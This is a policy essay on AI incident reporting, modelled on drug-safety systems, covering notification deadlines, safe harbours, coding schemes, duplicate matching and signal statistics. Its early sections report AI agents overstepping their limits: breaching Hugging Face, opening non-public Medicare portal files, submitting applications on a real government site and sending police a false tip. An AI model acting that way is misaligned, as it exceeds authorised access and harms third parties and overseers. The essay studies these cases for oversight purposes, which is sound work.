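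Thresholds for mandatory reporting exclude some incidents, so there may be no report to send to the country affected. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, compares how the EU and California dealt with the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but Californian officials said the incident did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

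The American federal position is less clear than the word "immediately" suggests. The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that President Trump created on 4 October 2026. Its statement followed a disclosure by the developer Anthropic, whose model had been practising on a copy of a US visa form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October.

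The task force called notification "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that it did not explain how it would enforce this. A week later its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. In mid-November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements. A developer that ignored the October statement would certainly risk angering the government, but it is unclear which rule it would have broken.

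Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrow in scope, covering national security and public safety, and says that details of its use are unclear. A relying state gets this information only if one of the companies passes it on.

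### The Medicare portal case

In 2026 the Australian government learned through an incident report that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There was no settled route for such reports. The model behind the agent was still in training, according to Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns*. The case therefore tests how notification works across borders, but does not show harm from a released product.

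- **June 2026:** The agent, which had the task of collecting Australian public health data, opened both public and non-public files on the portal.
- **July:** OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and OpenAI began to review its records for similar behaviour.
- **August:** The review turned up the Australian incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI told the Australian government by e-mail, using a public mailbox.
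- **13 October:** Singapore called on AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.
- **15 October:** OpenAI supported that call but did not commit to a deadline.
- **10 November:** The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

The dates up to October come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Other accounts differ. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, puts the notification in mid-September and says that the agent accessed data from Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and three other systems. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* counts three government websites in all, but HeadTopics compiles its articles partly with AI, so its details need more caution. The reports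 agree that the agent apparently obtained no personal data.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. Between 32 and 91 days passed from access to discovery, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the e-mail. A rule like California's, with a deadline 15 days after discovery, would have brought the notification forward by 25 days at most. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward by 7 to 37 days. Neither rule would have led to earlier discovery. To achieve that, a state would have to require developers to monitor their agents, or at least to search their records regularly.

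The e-mail also shows that a report can arrive and still not reach the right people. According to HeadTopics, Services Australia took four days to investigate the matter and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency. This may be why some accounts give mid-September as the date. HeadTopics also says the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the formal notification. OpenAI already knew about the incident by then. A staffed contact point for AI incidents, with an address that every large developer has on file, would cost little and would have dealt with this part of the problem.

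Singapore's senior minister K. Shanmugam called on companies to share details at once so that governments could understand events in real time, and said other countries had asked for the same. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", but acknowledged that it should have been much quicker with Australia. He also said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear straight away, and that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

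The medicines system solved this problem by separating the first report from the investigation. A manufacturer's 15-day reporting period begins before it has to be confident that its drug caused the harm, and it sends its analysis later. A similar rule for AI could start the reporting period when a developer has an affected party, a suspected system, a suspected harm or intrusion, and someone who can answer questions. A government that wants a deep analysis would still get one after the warning. The drawback is that governments would receive some false alarms.

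Australia's response is a large change from its earlier National AI Plan, which dropped proposals for mandatory safeguards and relied on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The plan provided for an AI Safety Institute to monitor harm, but without statutory powers. The government now intends to create a regulator that can impose penalties and test models independently. It is less certain how firm the reporting duty will be. Mint lists mandatory incident reporting among the accepted recommendations, while UA.News says that the government accepted a recommendation to *consider* it. HeadTopics reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government, but that it remains unclear how soon they would have to do so.

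### Why developers' logs matter more than drug companies' files

A drug company's safety files consist largely of reports from others, such as doctors and patients, because the company is not present when people take its drugs. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers handles every request and can keep a record of what the model did. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records, and no published account suggests that Services Australia had noticed it.

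Victims often cannot identify the cause without those records. Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model under test also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. A false tip from a model presumably looks much like one from a person, so the police would have needed someone to tell them that a model had sent it before they could report an AI incident.

A developer can also use logs to find out how far a fault extends. Once the pharmacist's report about the girl arrives, the developer of Model M could search for other conversations in Language L in which a parent asked about a dose of syrup, and count how often the assistant gave the daily maximum as a single dose. The search could also cover the neighbouring country where people speak the same language, before anyone there files a report. Nobody could do this for a medicine, because there is no central record of every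 tablet and its effect.

But the logs don't show what the user did after the model answered. The developer cannot tell whether a mother gave the syrup, checked the label or called a doctor, so it still needs reports from hospitals. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer stores little or nothing. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no logs. For those models, a relying state would have to get its evidence from deployers and users.

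Searching the logs is a large job. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times, and the company used AI to select material for people to examine. If the AI overlooks an incident, no human is likely to see it. A developer also has mixed motives when it searches for its own failures. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

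GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Both would help a relying state, which cannot open the logs itself but could send the developer a case report and ask it to search them and answer by a deadline. Without a preservation rule, the developer may have deleted the relevant conversations by the time the request arrives. The rule would also need a privacy limit, since the conversations that matter most here are often about people's health.

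### What press-based databases can replace

Until official reports exist, most public counts of AI incidents come from the press. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database take their entries mostly from news articles. AIAAIC, an independent collection of incidents and controversies, also relies mainly on the media and other public sources.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The OECD monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The difference suggests that the totals depend heavily on how each collection searches for and counts incidents. It is hard to tell from either total how common harm is. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, or more journalists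 covering the subject.

VigiBase has recently received almost 3 million reports a year, most of them about patients who never appeared in a newspaper. Journalists choose cases that are unusual or shocking, or that have reached a court, and the AI Incident Database reflects those choices because it draws on their reporting. On 21 September 2026 its front page showed five recent entries. Two were about police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, one was about fake sexual images, and one was about a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. The fifth, the only one that resembled an ordinary product fault, was about an AI note-taker that had reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

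Press-based entries can also arrive late. The database added one of the licence-plate cases in September 2026, although a local television station had reported the officer's arrest in October 2022. A delay of nearly four years matters little to a historian, but it is too long for a health ministry that has to decide whether to switch off an AI assistant.

These collections have advantages over an official system. They need no law or cooperation from developers, anyone can read them, and a company cannot keep an embarrassing incident out by arguing that it falls below a threshold. A striking new type of harm may well appear in them first. A relying state with no reporting system can start by checking them for incidents involving the models used on its territory, which takes few resources.

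Collections of press reports cannot replace case reports for common, undramatic faults such as a wrong dose or a rejected benefit claim. News stories may not name the model, and they rarely give its version. Coverage is also likely to be thinner in countries with few technology reporters and in languages that a monitor handles poorly. Foreign tests often cover these same countries and languages least. An official centre can accept a confidential report from a hospital that would never speak to a journalist. Press collections are more useful as a check on the official system. If they contain a serious case from Country A that its national centre never received, the centre can find out why.

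### Whether to protect developers that report promptly

A developer that finds an incident in its own logs may be the only party that knows about it, and reporting it can bring fines or lawsuits. This is the main argument for a safe harbour, a rule that spares a company some legal consequences if it reports in time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, and HeadTopics says that Australia expects to give those who report on time some protection from penalties.

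In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The programme removes names from the reports, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The authorities learn about many near misses this way that they would otherwise not hear about. But a pilot risks a career over one mistake, while a large AI company may treat a modest fine as a cost of business. A heavy penalty for hiding an incident might therefore influence the company more than an offer of protection.

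One objection to broad protection is that a developer could release a system carelessly, report each failure on time and face no penalty. If the protection also blocked private claims, the family of an injured child would lose its claim because of an arrangement between the company and the government. According to MeriTalk, Clayton holds that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. A safe harbour for prompt reports is compatible with that position only if the developer remains responsible for the harm itself.

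In November the American task force discussed legal relief, but the accounts disagree about who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg in Arabic, says officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA's account is closer to Geller's, referring to banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. Relief for victims encourages hospitals and banks to report attacks, but does nothing to make a developer search its logs.

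Drug regulation offers companies a more limited protection, which would suit AI better as a starting point. Under American rules, a manufacturer that submits a case report does not admit that its medicine caused the reaction, and it can say so in the report. It is still liable if the product is defective. An AI law could copy these rules, waive or reduce regulatory fines the first time a company reports promptly, and impose a much larger fine for concealment.

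One country's safe harbour does not bind another's courts, which is a problem for relying states. Suppose the United States promises leniency to a developer that reports an incident in Country A. The developer may still fear a fine from Country A and ask the United States to keep the report confidential. If the United States agrees, the evidence it receives will not reach the country where the harm occurred. The United States could avoid this by granting leniency only if the developer also notifies Country A. Country A could offer similar terms to developers that contact it directly.

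## Coding reports the same way and removing duplicates

Once a report reaches a national centre, staff have to translate it into codes that analysts in other countries can search. Someone also has to check whether the same case is already in the database.

### From a clinic to VigiBase

Suppose a woman of 64 who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis comes to a clinic with a dry cough and shortness of breath. A scan shows inflamed lung tissue. Her doctor suspects the methotrexate, stops it and sends a report to the national centre. Many centres record and code such reports in VigiFlow, a web-based system that UMC supplies to programme members, and use it to send them to VigiBase. Centres with their own databases, such as those in the United States and Britain, export files to VigiBase instead.

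Either way, the report is sent as an E2B message, which has numbered fields for the sender, the reporter, the patient, the reactions, the drugs and the written account. In the current version, field D.5 holds the patient's sex, with 1 for male and 2 for female, so a French form and a Japanese form record it the same way. Each case has its own number, which follow-up reports should repeat.

Organisations can fill in the same format in different ways. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) had to ignore every date of 1 January in VigiBase because some organisations used to enter that date when they did not know the day and month.

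Most of the codes come from two dictionaries. One is WHODrug, which UMC maintains. It links each product name to its active ingredients and to a classification of medicines by use. A search for paracetamol therefore also finds reports that mention Panadol, Doliprane or Tylenol, and American reports that call the ingredient acetaminophen.

The other dictionary is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which covers reactions. It has over 80,000 terms on five levels, according to Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*. A coder might classify the woman's reaction like this:

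- **Lowest level term:** the entry closest to the doctor's own words
- **Preferred term:** "Interstitial lung disease", a single medical concept
- **High level term:** "Parenchymal lung disorders NEC" (not elsewhere classified)
- **High level group term:** "Lower respiratory tract disorders (excluding obstruction and infection)"
- **System organ class:** "Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders"

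Analysts mostly count preferred terms, so the choice at that level matters most.

UMC also gives each report a completeness score, called vigiGrade, which Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist introduced in 2013. The score starts at 1 and falls for each missing item. It halves if the time between taking the drug and the reaction is missing. A missing age, sex, outcome or indication (the condition the drug was meant to treat) takes off 30%, and a missing lesser item, such as the dose, takes off 10%. A report that lacks only the time to onset and the indication scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The median for reports since 2015 is also 0.35, up from 0.32 before, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres.

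A field can be filled in without providing useful information. The share of VigiBase reports with an indication rose from 51% before 2015 to 69% afterwards, but the share listing "product used for unknown indication" also rose, from 11% to 22%.

### How a code can hide a harm or create one

The person who coded the woman's report could reasonably have chosen a different preferred term. Interstitial lung disease is a group of more than 150 disorders, and MedDRA has separate preferred terms for several of them. It also has terms for vaguer descriptions, such as "pneumonitis" (inflamed lungs) and "pulmonary toxicity".

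Freppel and colleagues examined how VigiBase reports describe this kind of damage for five drugs known to cause it. For methotrexate, "interstitial lung disease" made up only 36% of the relevant terms, "pneumonitis" 17% and "pulmonary fibrosis" 15%. For nivolumab, a cancer drug, "pneumonitis" was the most common term, at 42%.

The choice of term depended partly on who reported and where. Reports from France and Japan used "interstitial lung disease" in 55% to 96% of cases, while American and German reports more often used "pneumonitis". Patients and other reporters without medical training also used "pneumonitis" more often, in 63% of their nivolumab reports. A newer term, "immune-mediated lung disease", came into use around 2019, almost exclusively among health professionals.

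Coding the same harm under different terms can hide it. Suppose VigiBase holds ten reports of the same lung disease after a new drug: four under "interstitial lung disease", three under "pneumonitis", two under "pulmonary fibrosis" and one under "lung infiltration". An analyst who checks one preferred term at a time and requires at least five reports for each, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did, will miss the harm.

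Differences in coding between countries can also make one drug look more dangerous than another. Suppose two drugs cause interstitial lung disease equally often and each has 100 reports of it. One sells mainly in Japan, where coders use the term "interstitial lung disease" for 80 of the reports. The other sells mainly in the United States, where coders use it for 30. Anyone who counts only that term will conclude that the first drug is more than two and a half times as dangerous.

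MedDRA offers ready-made searches, called Standardised MedDRA Queries, that group related terms. The narrow search for interstitial lung disease covers 47 preferred terms, and the broad one adds 36 more but returns more irrelevant cases. Researchers often don't use these searches. Freppel and colleagues reviewed 22 published studies of drugs and this disease, and half had searched by preferred term instead. Only six had checked whether different choices changed their results, and none discussed how coding had changed over time.

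### Why the same case arrives several times

The woman's doctor may report the case to the national centre and also to the manufacturer, which passes it on to authorities in several countries. The woman may also report it herself. If the doctor publishes the case in a journal, every company that sells methotrexate may find the article and report the case again. If a follow-up arrives without the original case number, the centre may record it as a new patient. These duplicates can all end up in VigiBase, where they inflate the counts and can mislead anyone reading the cases.

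The 27 million drug reports that Barrett and colleagues used form about 360 trillion pairs, too many to check for duplicates by hand. UMC's matching software, vigiMatch, compares roughly a billion pairs a second, so comparing them all would take about four days. It considers only pairs of reports that share at least one active ingredient and at least one system organ class.

vigiMatch gives each pair a score based on how surprising its similarities are. If a detail appears in a proportion *p* of reports, two unrelated reports both contain it with probability *p*². Two reports of one case both contain it with probability close to *p*. The detail is therefore about 1/*p* times as likely if the reports describe the same case, and the logarithm of that ratio is its score. Using logarithms means that the software can add up the scores for different details. In base 2, a match on sex scores about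 1, because about half of patients are women. A match on a drug that appears in 1 of 10,000 reports scores about 13.3. (The full formula also allows for recording errors.)

A mismatch lowers the score, but less for reactions than for drugs, because two coders may well describe the same reaction differently. A detail missing from either report does not affect the score.

The previous version, vigiMatch2017, used worldwide frequencies, which made unrelated patients look like duplicates in countries whose medicines differ from the global pattern. Suppose a malaria drug appears in 1 of 10,000 reports worldwide but in 1 of 20 in one country. Two reports from that country that both mention the drug should score 4.3 points, but vigiMatch2017 would give them 13.3.

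The new version, vigiMatch2025, takes into account how often each drug and reaction appears in the reporting country's reports. It also picks out dates from the written account and checks whether one report quotes the other's case number. UMC trained it on pairs of reports that people had already labelled, using a support vector machine, a method that finds the widest gap between two groups of examples. The match score is still a weighted sum, so a reviewer can see which details led to a match.

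Barrett and colleagues tested it on duplicates that the American, British, Dutch and Spanish authorities had confirmed, and on some of UMC's own. The national authorities supplied about 10,800 pairs of drug reports and 325 pairs of vaccine reports. The researchers used half of these to check the model during development and kept the other half for the final test. To see how often the software wrongly flagged pairs as duplicates, they also ran each model on random pairs until it had flagged 100, which a doctor on the team then reviewed.

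| Measure | Old version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known duplicates found (recall), range across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |
| Flagged pairs that really were duplicates (precision) | 41% | 54% | 92% |

For drugs, the gain in recall is more convincing than the gain in precision. The new version found more duplicates in every test set, even when the researchers stopped it from using quoted case numbers, which were unusually common in the British, Dutch and Spanish sets. Precision rose from 41% to 54%, a gain slightly too small to rule out chance. Nearly half of the drug pairs the new version flagged were still not duplicates, so it would be unwise to delete reports without a human check.

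The difference was much larger for two African countries. In the first, removing every duplicate suspected by the old version would have cut 19,042 reports to 13,363, a loss of 30%, while the new version would have left 18,756. In the second, the loss would have fallen from 20% to 3%. The doctor checked 15 of the old version's matches from each country and found no real duplicates. With samples this small, the true share of real duplicates in each country could still be as high as 18%, but most of the reports that the old version marked for removal were probably about different patients. Losing nearly a third of its reports would be a serious problem for a small country that joins a shared database to study rare cases.

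### Eleven million reports in two databases

The same report can also appear in more than one database. VigiBase receives reports from the United States, and Panajotovikj and Mestres estimate that it shares about 11.1 million reports with FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database, which mainly covers medicines. That is 55% of FAERS after duplicates are removed, and 28% of VigiBase. A researcher who finds the same pattern in both databases therefore does not have two independent confirmations.

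Their matching rules are simpler than UMC's. Two reports count as one if they agree on every compared field, including the drugs, reactions, age, sex, region, indication and day of the reaction. The rules allow a single missing entry or a one-character difference in the reactions, the indication or the "basis" field, which records whether a drug is suspected.

The authors acknowledge that their rules can discard genuine reports or leave duplicates in place, and that they did not test how much the total depends on those rules. One rule that looks particularly risky treats a field left empty in both reports as a match, whereas vigiMatch ignores it. Two reports of nausea after paracetamol with no age, sex or date would thus look identical. Sex is missing from 46% of FAERS reports, excluding those for COVID-19 vaccines. This may be one reason why removing duplicates shrank FAERS by 23% and VigiBase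 by only 7%, though FAERS may simply contain more duplicates.

### What an AI report form should standardise

The closest thing AI has to E2B is the OECD's common reporting framework, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe. They collected 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are compulsory:

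- a title
- a description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Several fields on the form have fixed answers, which a shared pool needs. Reporters choose the country and industry from lists, and the severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so they can also submit events that have not yet caused harm. They can give the steps to reproduce the incident in an optional field. This field has no real counterpart in drug-safety reporting, and it would be very useful when someone can still query the model.

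However, the compulsory fields are poorly suited to matching duplicate reports. Someone can file a complete report without naming the system, the developer, the country or the date. The system's name and version are entered as free text, so one model could appear under several spellings. None of the 29 fields holds a case number or a link to an earlier report. The form also requires supporting material, which would exclude a nurse who telephones about something she saw on a patient's screen. Perset and colleagues expect national authorities to adapt the framework and make more fields compulsory. A relying state could therefore adopt it, require the system's name and add a case number without departing from the OECD's intentions.

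The existing public collections would be hard to merge. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC as they stood in May 2024 and found only six compatible fields: incident number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Only AIAAIC recorded the country and the system's name, and only the AI Incident Database recorded who was harmed, so a search for all harm to children from one named system would have needed fields from both.

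The two collections also overlap, much as VigiBase and FAERS do. AIAAIC was the named submitter of 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. The AI Incident Database groups news articles about the same incident. In March 2026 it held 5,499 articles and other reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor starts from articles that a news platform has already grouped. Grouping works for press coverage because the articles usually describe one public event. It would work less well for case reports, where one fault may harm hundreds of people who don't know each other.

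### A shared vocabulary for AI harm

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk. The main candidates for classifying incidents are a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University; two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), from people connected with the AI Incident Database. The case of the girl who received a paracetamol overdose on an assistant's advice shows what each scheme would record.

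| Vocabulary | What it classifies | Possible entry for the girl's case |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Whether harm is tangible and has occurred, and its type | Tangible harm to physical health, which has occurred |
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical failure, each marked known or potential | Answering questions; language model; failure not yet known |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused the event, whether on purpose, and when | AI; unintentional; after release |
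| MIT domain | Seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions | False information, overreliance by the user, or lack of capability |

None of these schemes could replace MedDRA. CSET's physical harm category would group the girl with someone hit by a self-driving car. Coding a case under GMF means giving a technical cause, which a pharmacist cannot know. MIT's list of domains has at least three plausible places for the case, so two countries could file it differently and repeat the problem of pneumonitis and interstitial lung disease. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole AI Incident Database. They also warn that a scheme based on technology ages quickly, since one designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

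Sidhu and colleagues argue that several vocabularies can be useful side by side because causes and harms are different things. That seems right, and a shared pool could use each vocabulary for a different purpose. It could code bodily harm with MedDRA, which already has terms for overdoses and which medicines centres know how to use. CSET's categories could cover financial loss or breaches of rights. MIT's three causal questions are short enough for the first report, and investigators could add GMF's technical causes later.

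The pool would still need a list of what AI systems do wrong, about as specific as MedDRA's preferred terms. "Recommended more than the maximum dose" would be a useful entry, but "error" would be too vague. Grouping the terms into broader categories would let an analyst search for all faulty medical advice at once. The pool should also publish standard searches from the start, because coders in different countries will develop different habits.

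### A dictionary of AI products

An AI equivalent of WHODrug would be harder to maintain than the original, which can link a name to an ingredient permanently. The pharmacy chain's assistant may run on one version of Model M in March and another in April. Each entry therefore needs to show the dates when it applies, and the dictionary has to keep old entries.

The entry for the girl's case, with invented details, might look like this:

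| What to record | Entry | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and deployer | Advice assistant, mobile app; pharmacy chain, Country A | It is the name a patient or pharmacist will report |
| Developer | Company D, based in Country B | It holds the logs and can correct the model |
| Model | Model M | It connects products that share a fault |
| Version | 2.1 | A fault may appear or disappear with an update |
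| Dates | 10 February to 20 March 2027 | They allow a centre to work out the version from the day of the event |
| Deployer's settings | Instruction set 14; Language L; standard safety filter | The fault may lie in the deployer's instructions |
| Connected tools | Product catalogue; no dose calculator | The model may have passed on a wrong figure from elsewhere, or lacked a tool that would have prevented the error |

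The pharmacist who reports the overdose needs to know only the app's name and the date. The national centre can look up the rest, as a medicines coder looks up a brand. For this to work, deployers would have to register each product and update its entry whenever they changed the model, the settings or the tools. Developers would have to give every version a stable identifier, including versions they now replace without announcing the change.

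If deployers consider their instructions to the model a trade secret, the dictionary could hold only a digital fingerprint of them, which is a short code calculated from the text. The deployer would keep the text and show it to an investigator if necessary. Investigators could compare fingerprints to check whether two incidents happened under identical instructions, though even correcting a comma changes the fingerprint completely. Fingerprints would also help identify models whose weights are public, since a renamed copy has the same fingerprint if the file is otherwise unaltered.

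Reports should record which tools a system was connected to, because more and more systems act through them by searching the web, sending messages or running programs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the main public collections and finds that none requires reports to describe how an agent came to act as it did. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for autonomy and causes, while the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and MIT's tracker do not explicitly record either.

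### Matching the girl's case across two countries

Suppose the pharmacy chain forwards the mother's complaint to Company D. The company finds the conversation in its logs and reports it to the authority in Country B, where it has its headquarters. Both countries send their records to the shared pool. Country A's record comes from a hospital that has seen the girl, while Country B's comes from Company D, which has only seen the conversation.

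The table scores the pair in the same way as vigiMatch, with invented frequencies and penalties.

| Detail | Country A, record A-0001 | Country B, record B-0417 | Frequency in the pool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pharmacy chain's advice assistant | Model M 2.1, pharmacy chain's account | 1 in 500 | +9.0 |
| Date of advice | 3 March 2027 | 3 March 2027 | 1 in 365 | +8.5 |
| Age | 2 | 2 | 1 in 100 | +6.6 |
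| Sex | Girl | Girl ("my daughter") | 1 in 2 | +1.0 |
| Harm | Paracetamol overdose | Wrong dose information | Mismatch | −2.0 |
| Outcome | Hospital admission | Unknown | Missing | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **+23.1** |

A score of 23.1 means that these similarities are about 9 million times (2 to the power of 23.1) as likely if the records describe one case as if they describe two. If the pool holds 100,000 other records and one of them is the duplicate, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favor of this record being the duplicate. A reviewer would then confirm the match and link the records. Linking is safer than deleting either record, because Country A's contains the injury and Country B's contains the version, and a later reviewer can undo a link.

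Without the dictionary, the software would treat "advice assistant" and "Model M 2.1" as different products. The pair would then lose 5 points instead of gaining 9, which would lower the total to 9.1 and put the odds at about 180 to 1 against a match. If the pool also copied UMC's rule that a pair must share an ingredient, the software would not compare the records at all.

Even with a good dictionary, records of two different children could be mistaken for duplicates. Suppose another two-year-old girl in Country A received the same advice from the same app that evening and also had an overdose. Her record would match A-0001 on product, date, age, sex and harm. If 1 in 200 records in the pool concerned an overdose, the pair would score 32.7, well above the score for the true duplicate. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem in vaccination campaigns, where many similar people receive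 one product within a few days. AI faults may cause this problem routinely, because an update reaches every user at once.

More detail would help, such as the girl's weight or the minute her mother asked. It would be better if every assistant showed a short reference number for each conversation. The mother's screenshot would then contain the same number as Company D's log, and the pool could match the two records without guessing. The number would have to be random, so that it revealed nothing about the family to anyone without access to the log. If Company D later sent a group report covering 5,000 similar conversations, the pool could also use the number to recognise the girl's conversation and avoid counting her twice.

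## Finding a warning in the pooled reports

After staff have coded the reports and linked the duplicates, analysts can search the pool for harms that no single country would notice. Suppose a medicine harms 1 user in 10,000, ten countries have 5,000 new users each per year, and an analyst needs three reports to notice a pattern. Each country will have half a case a year on average, and the pool will have five. If cases occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* cases when the average is λ is close to e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!, the Poisson distribution. Subtracting the chances of zero, one and two cases from 1 gives the chance of at least three:

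- **One country:** 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 1.4%
- **The pool:** 1 − e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 12.5) ≈ 87.5%

If the ten countries kept their reports to themselves, the chance that at least one of them received three in a year would be only about 13.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from pooling the reports rather than from having ten teams looking for warnings.

These figures apply only if every case is reported. If people report only one case in ten, which is better than the median reporting rate for medicines, the pool does no better than one country with perfect reporting.

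| Situation | Reports per year, on average | Chance of at least three in a year | Average wait for the third report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, every case reported | 0.5 | 1.4% | 6 years |
| Ten countries, every case reported | 5 | 87.5% | 7 months |
| One country, one case in ten reported | 0.05 | 0.002% | 60 years |
| Ten countries, one case in ten reported | 0.5 | 1.4% | 6 years |
| A hundred countries, one case in ten reported | 5 | 87.5% | 7 months |

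If reporting is poor, a pool needs about a hundred countries of this size to find the harm within a year. VigiBase has more than that, but an AI pool would presumably start with far fewer.

A large pool also creates a problem, because it will contain three reports of almost anything. Panajotovikj and Mestres count about 7.5 million different drug-reaction pairs in VigiBase, excluding COVID-19 vaccines. Analysts need to know which pairs appear more often than expected.

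### How analysts calculate what to expect

Take an invented database of 1,000,000 reports. Of these, 2,000 mention a certain drug, 1,000 mention a certain reaction, and 12 mention both.

| | Reports with the reaction | Reports without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 (*a*) | 1,988 (*b*) | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 988 (*c*) | 997,012 (*d*) | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

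The reaction appears in 0.1% of all reports. If it were unrelated to the drug, it should appear in about 0.1% of the drug's 2,000 reports, so the expected count is 2. The database contains 12 such reports. Three common statistics express this excess in slightly different ways.

The **proportional reporting ratio** divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

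[*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)] = (12 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (988 ÷ 998,000) ≈ 6.06

The **reporting odds ratio** uses odds instead of shares. Among the drug's reports, the odds of the reaction are 12 to 1,988, and among the others they are 988 to 997,012:

(*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*) ≈ 6.09

The two are almost equal here because the reaction is rare.

UMC's own measure is the **information component**, which compares the observed count with the expected count:

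log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.32

A value of 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, and each further point doubles the ratio. The added halves matter most for rare pairs. Suppose a database has one report of a pair with an expected count of 0.001. The plain ratio is 1,000, which looks alarming, but one report could easily be a coincidence. Adding the halves lowers the ratio to about 3. *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011) proposes this adjustment, called shrinkage, because the plain ratio is sensitive to chance when the expected count is low.

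Each statistic also has an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. In the example, the 95% interval is 3.4 to 10.7 for the proportional reporting ratio and 1.4 to 3.0 for the information component. Analysts usually flag a pair if even the lower end of the interval shows an excess. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* gives two rules of this kind. One uses the reporting odds ratio, the European Medicines Agency's measure, and requires at least three reports and a lower end of at least 1. The other follows UMC and requires the lower end of the information component to be above 0.

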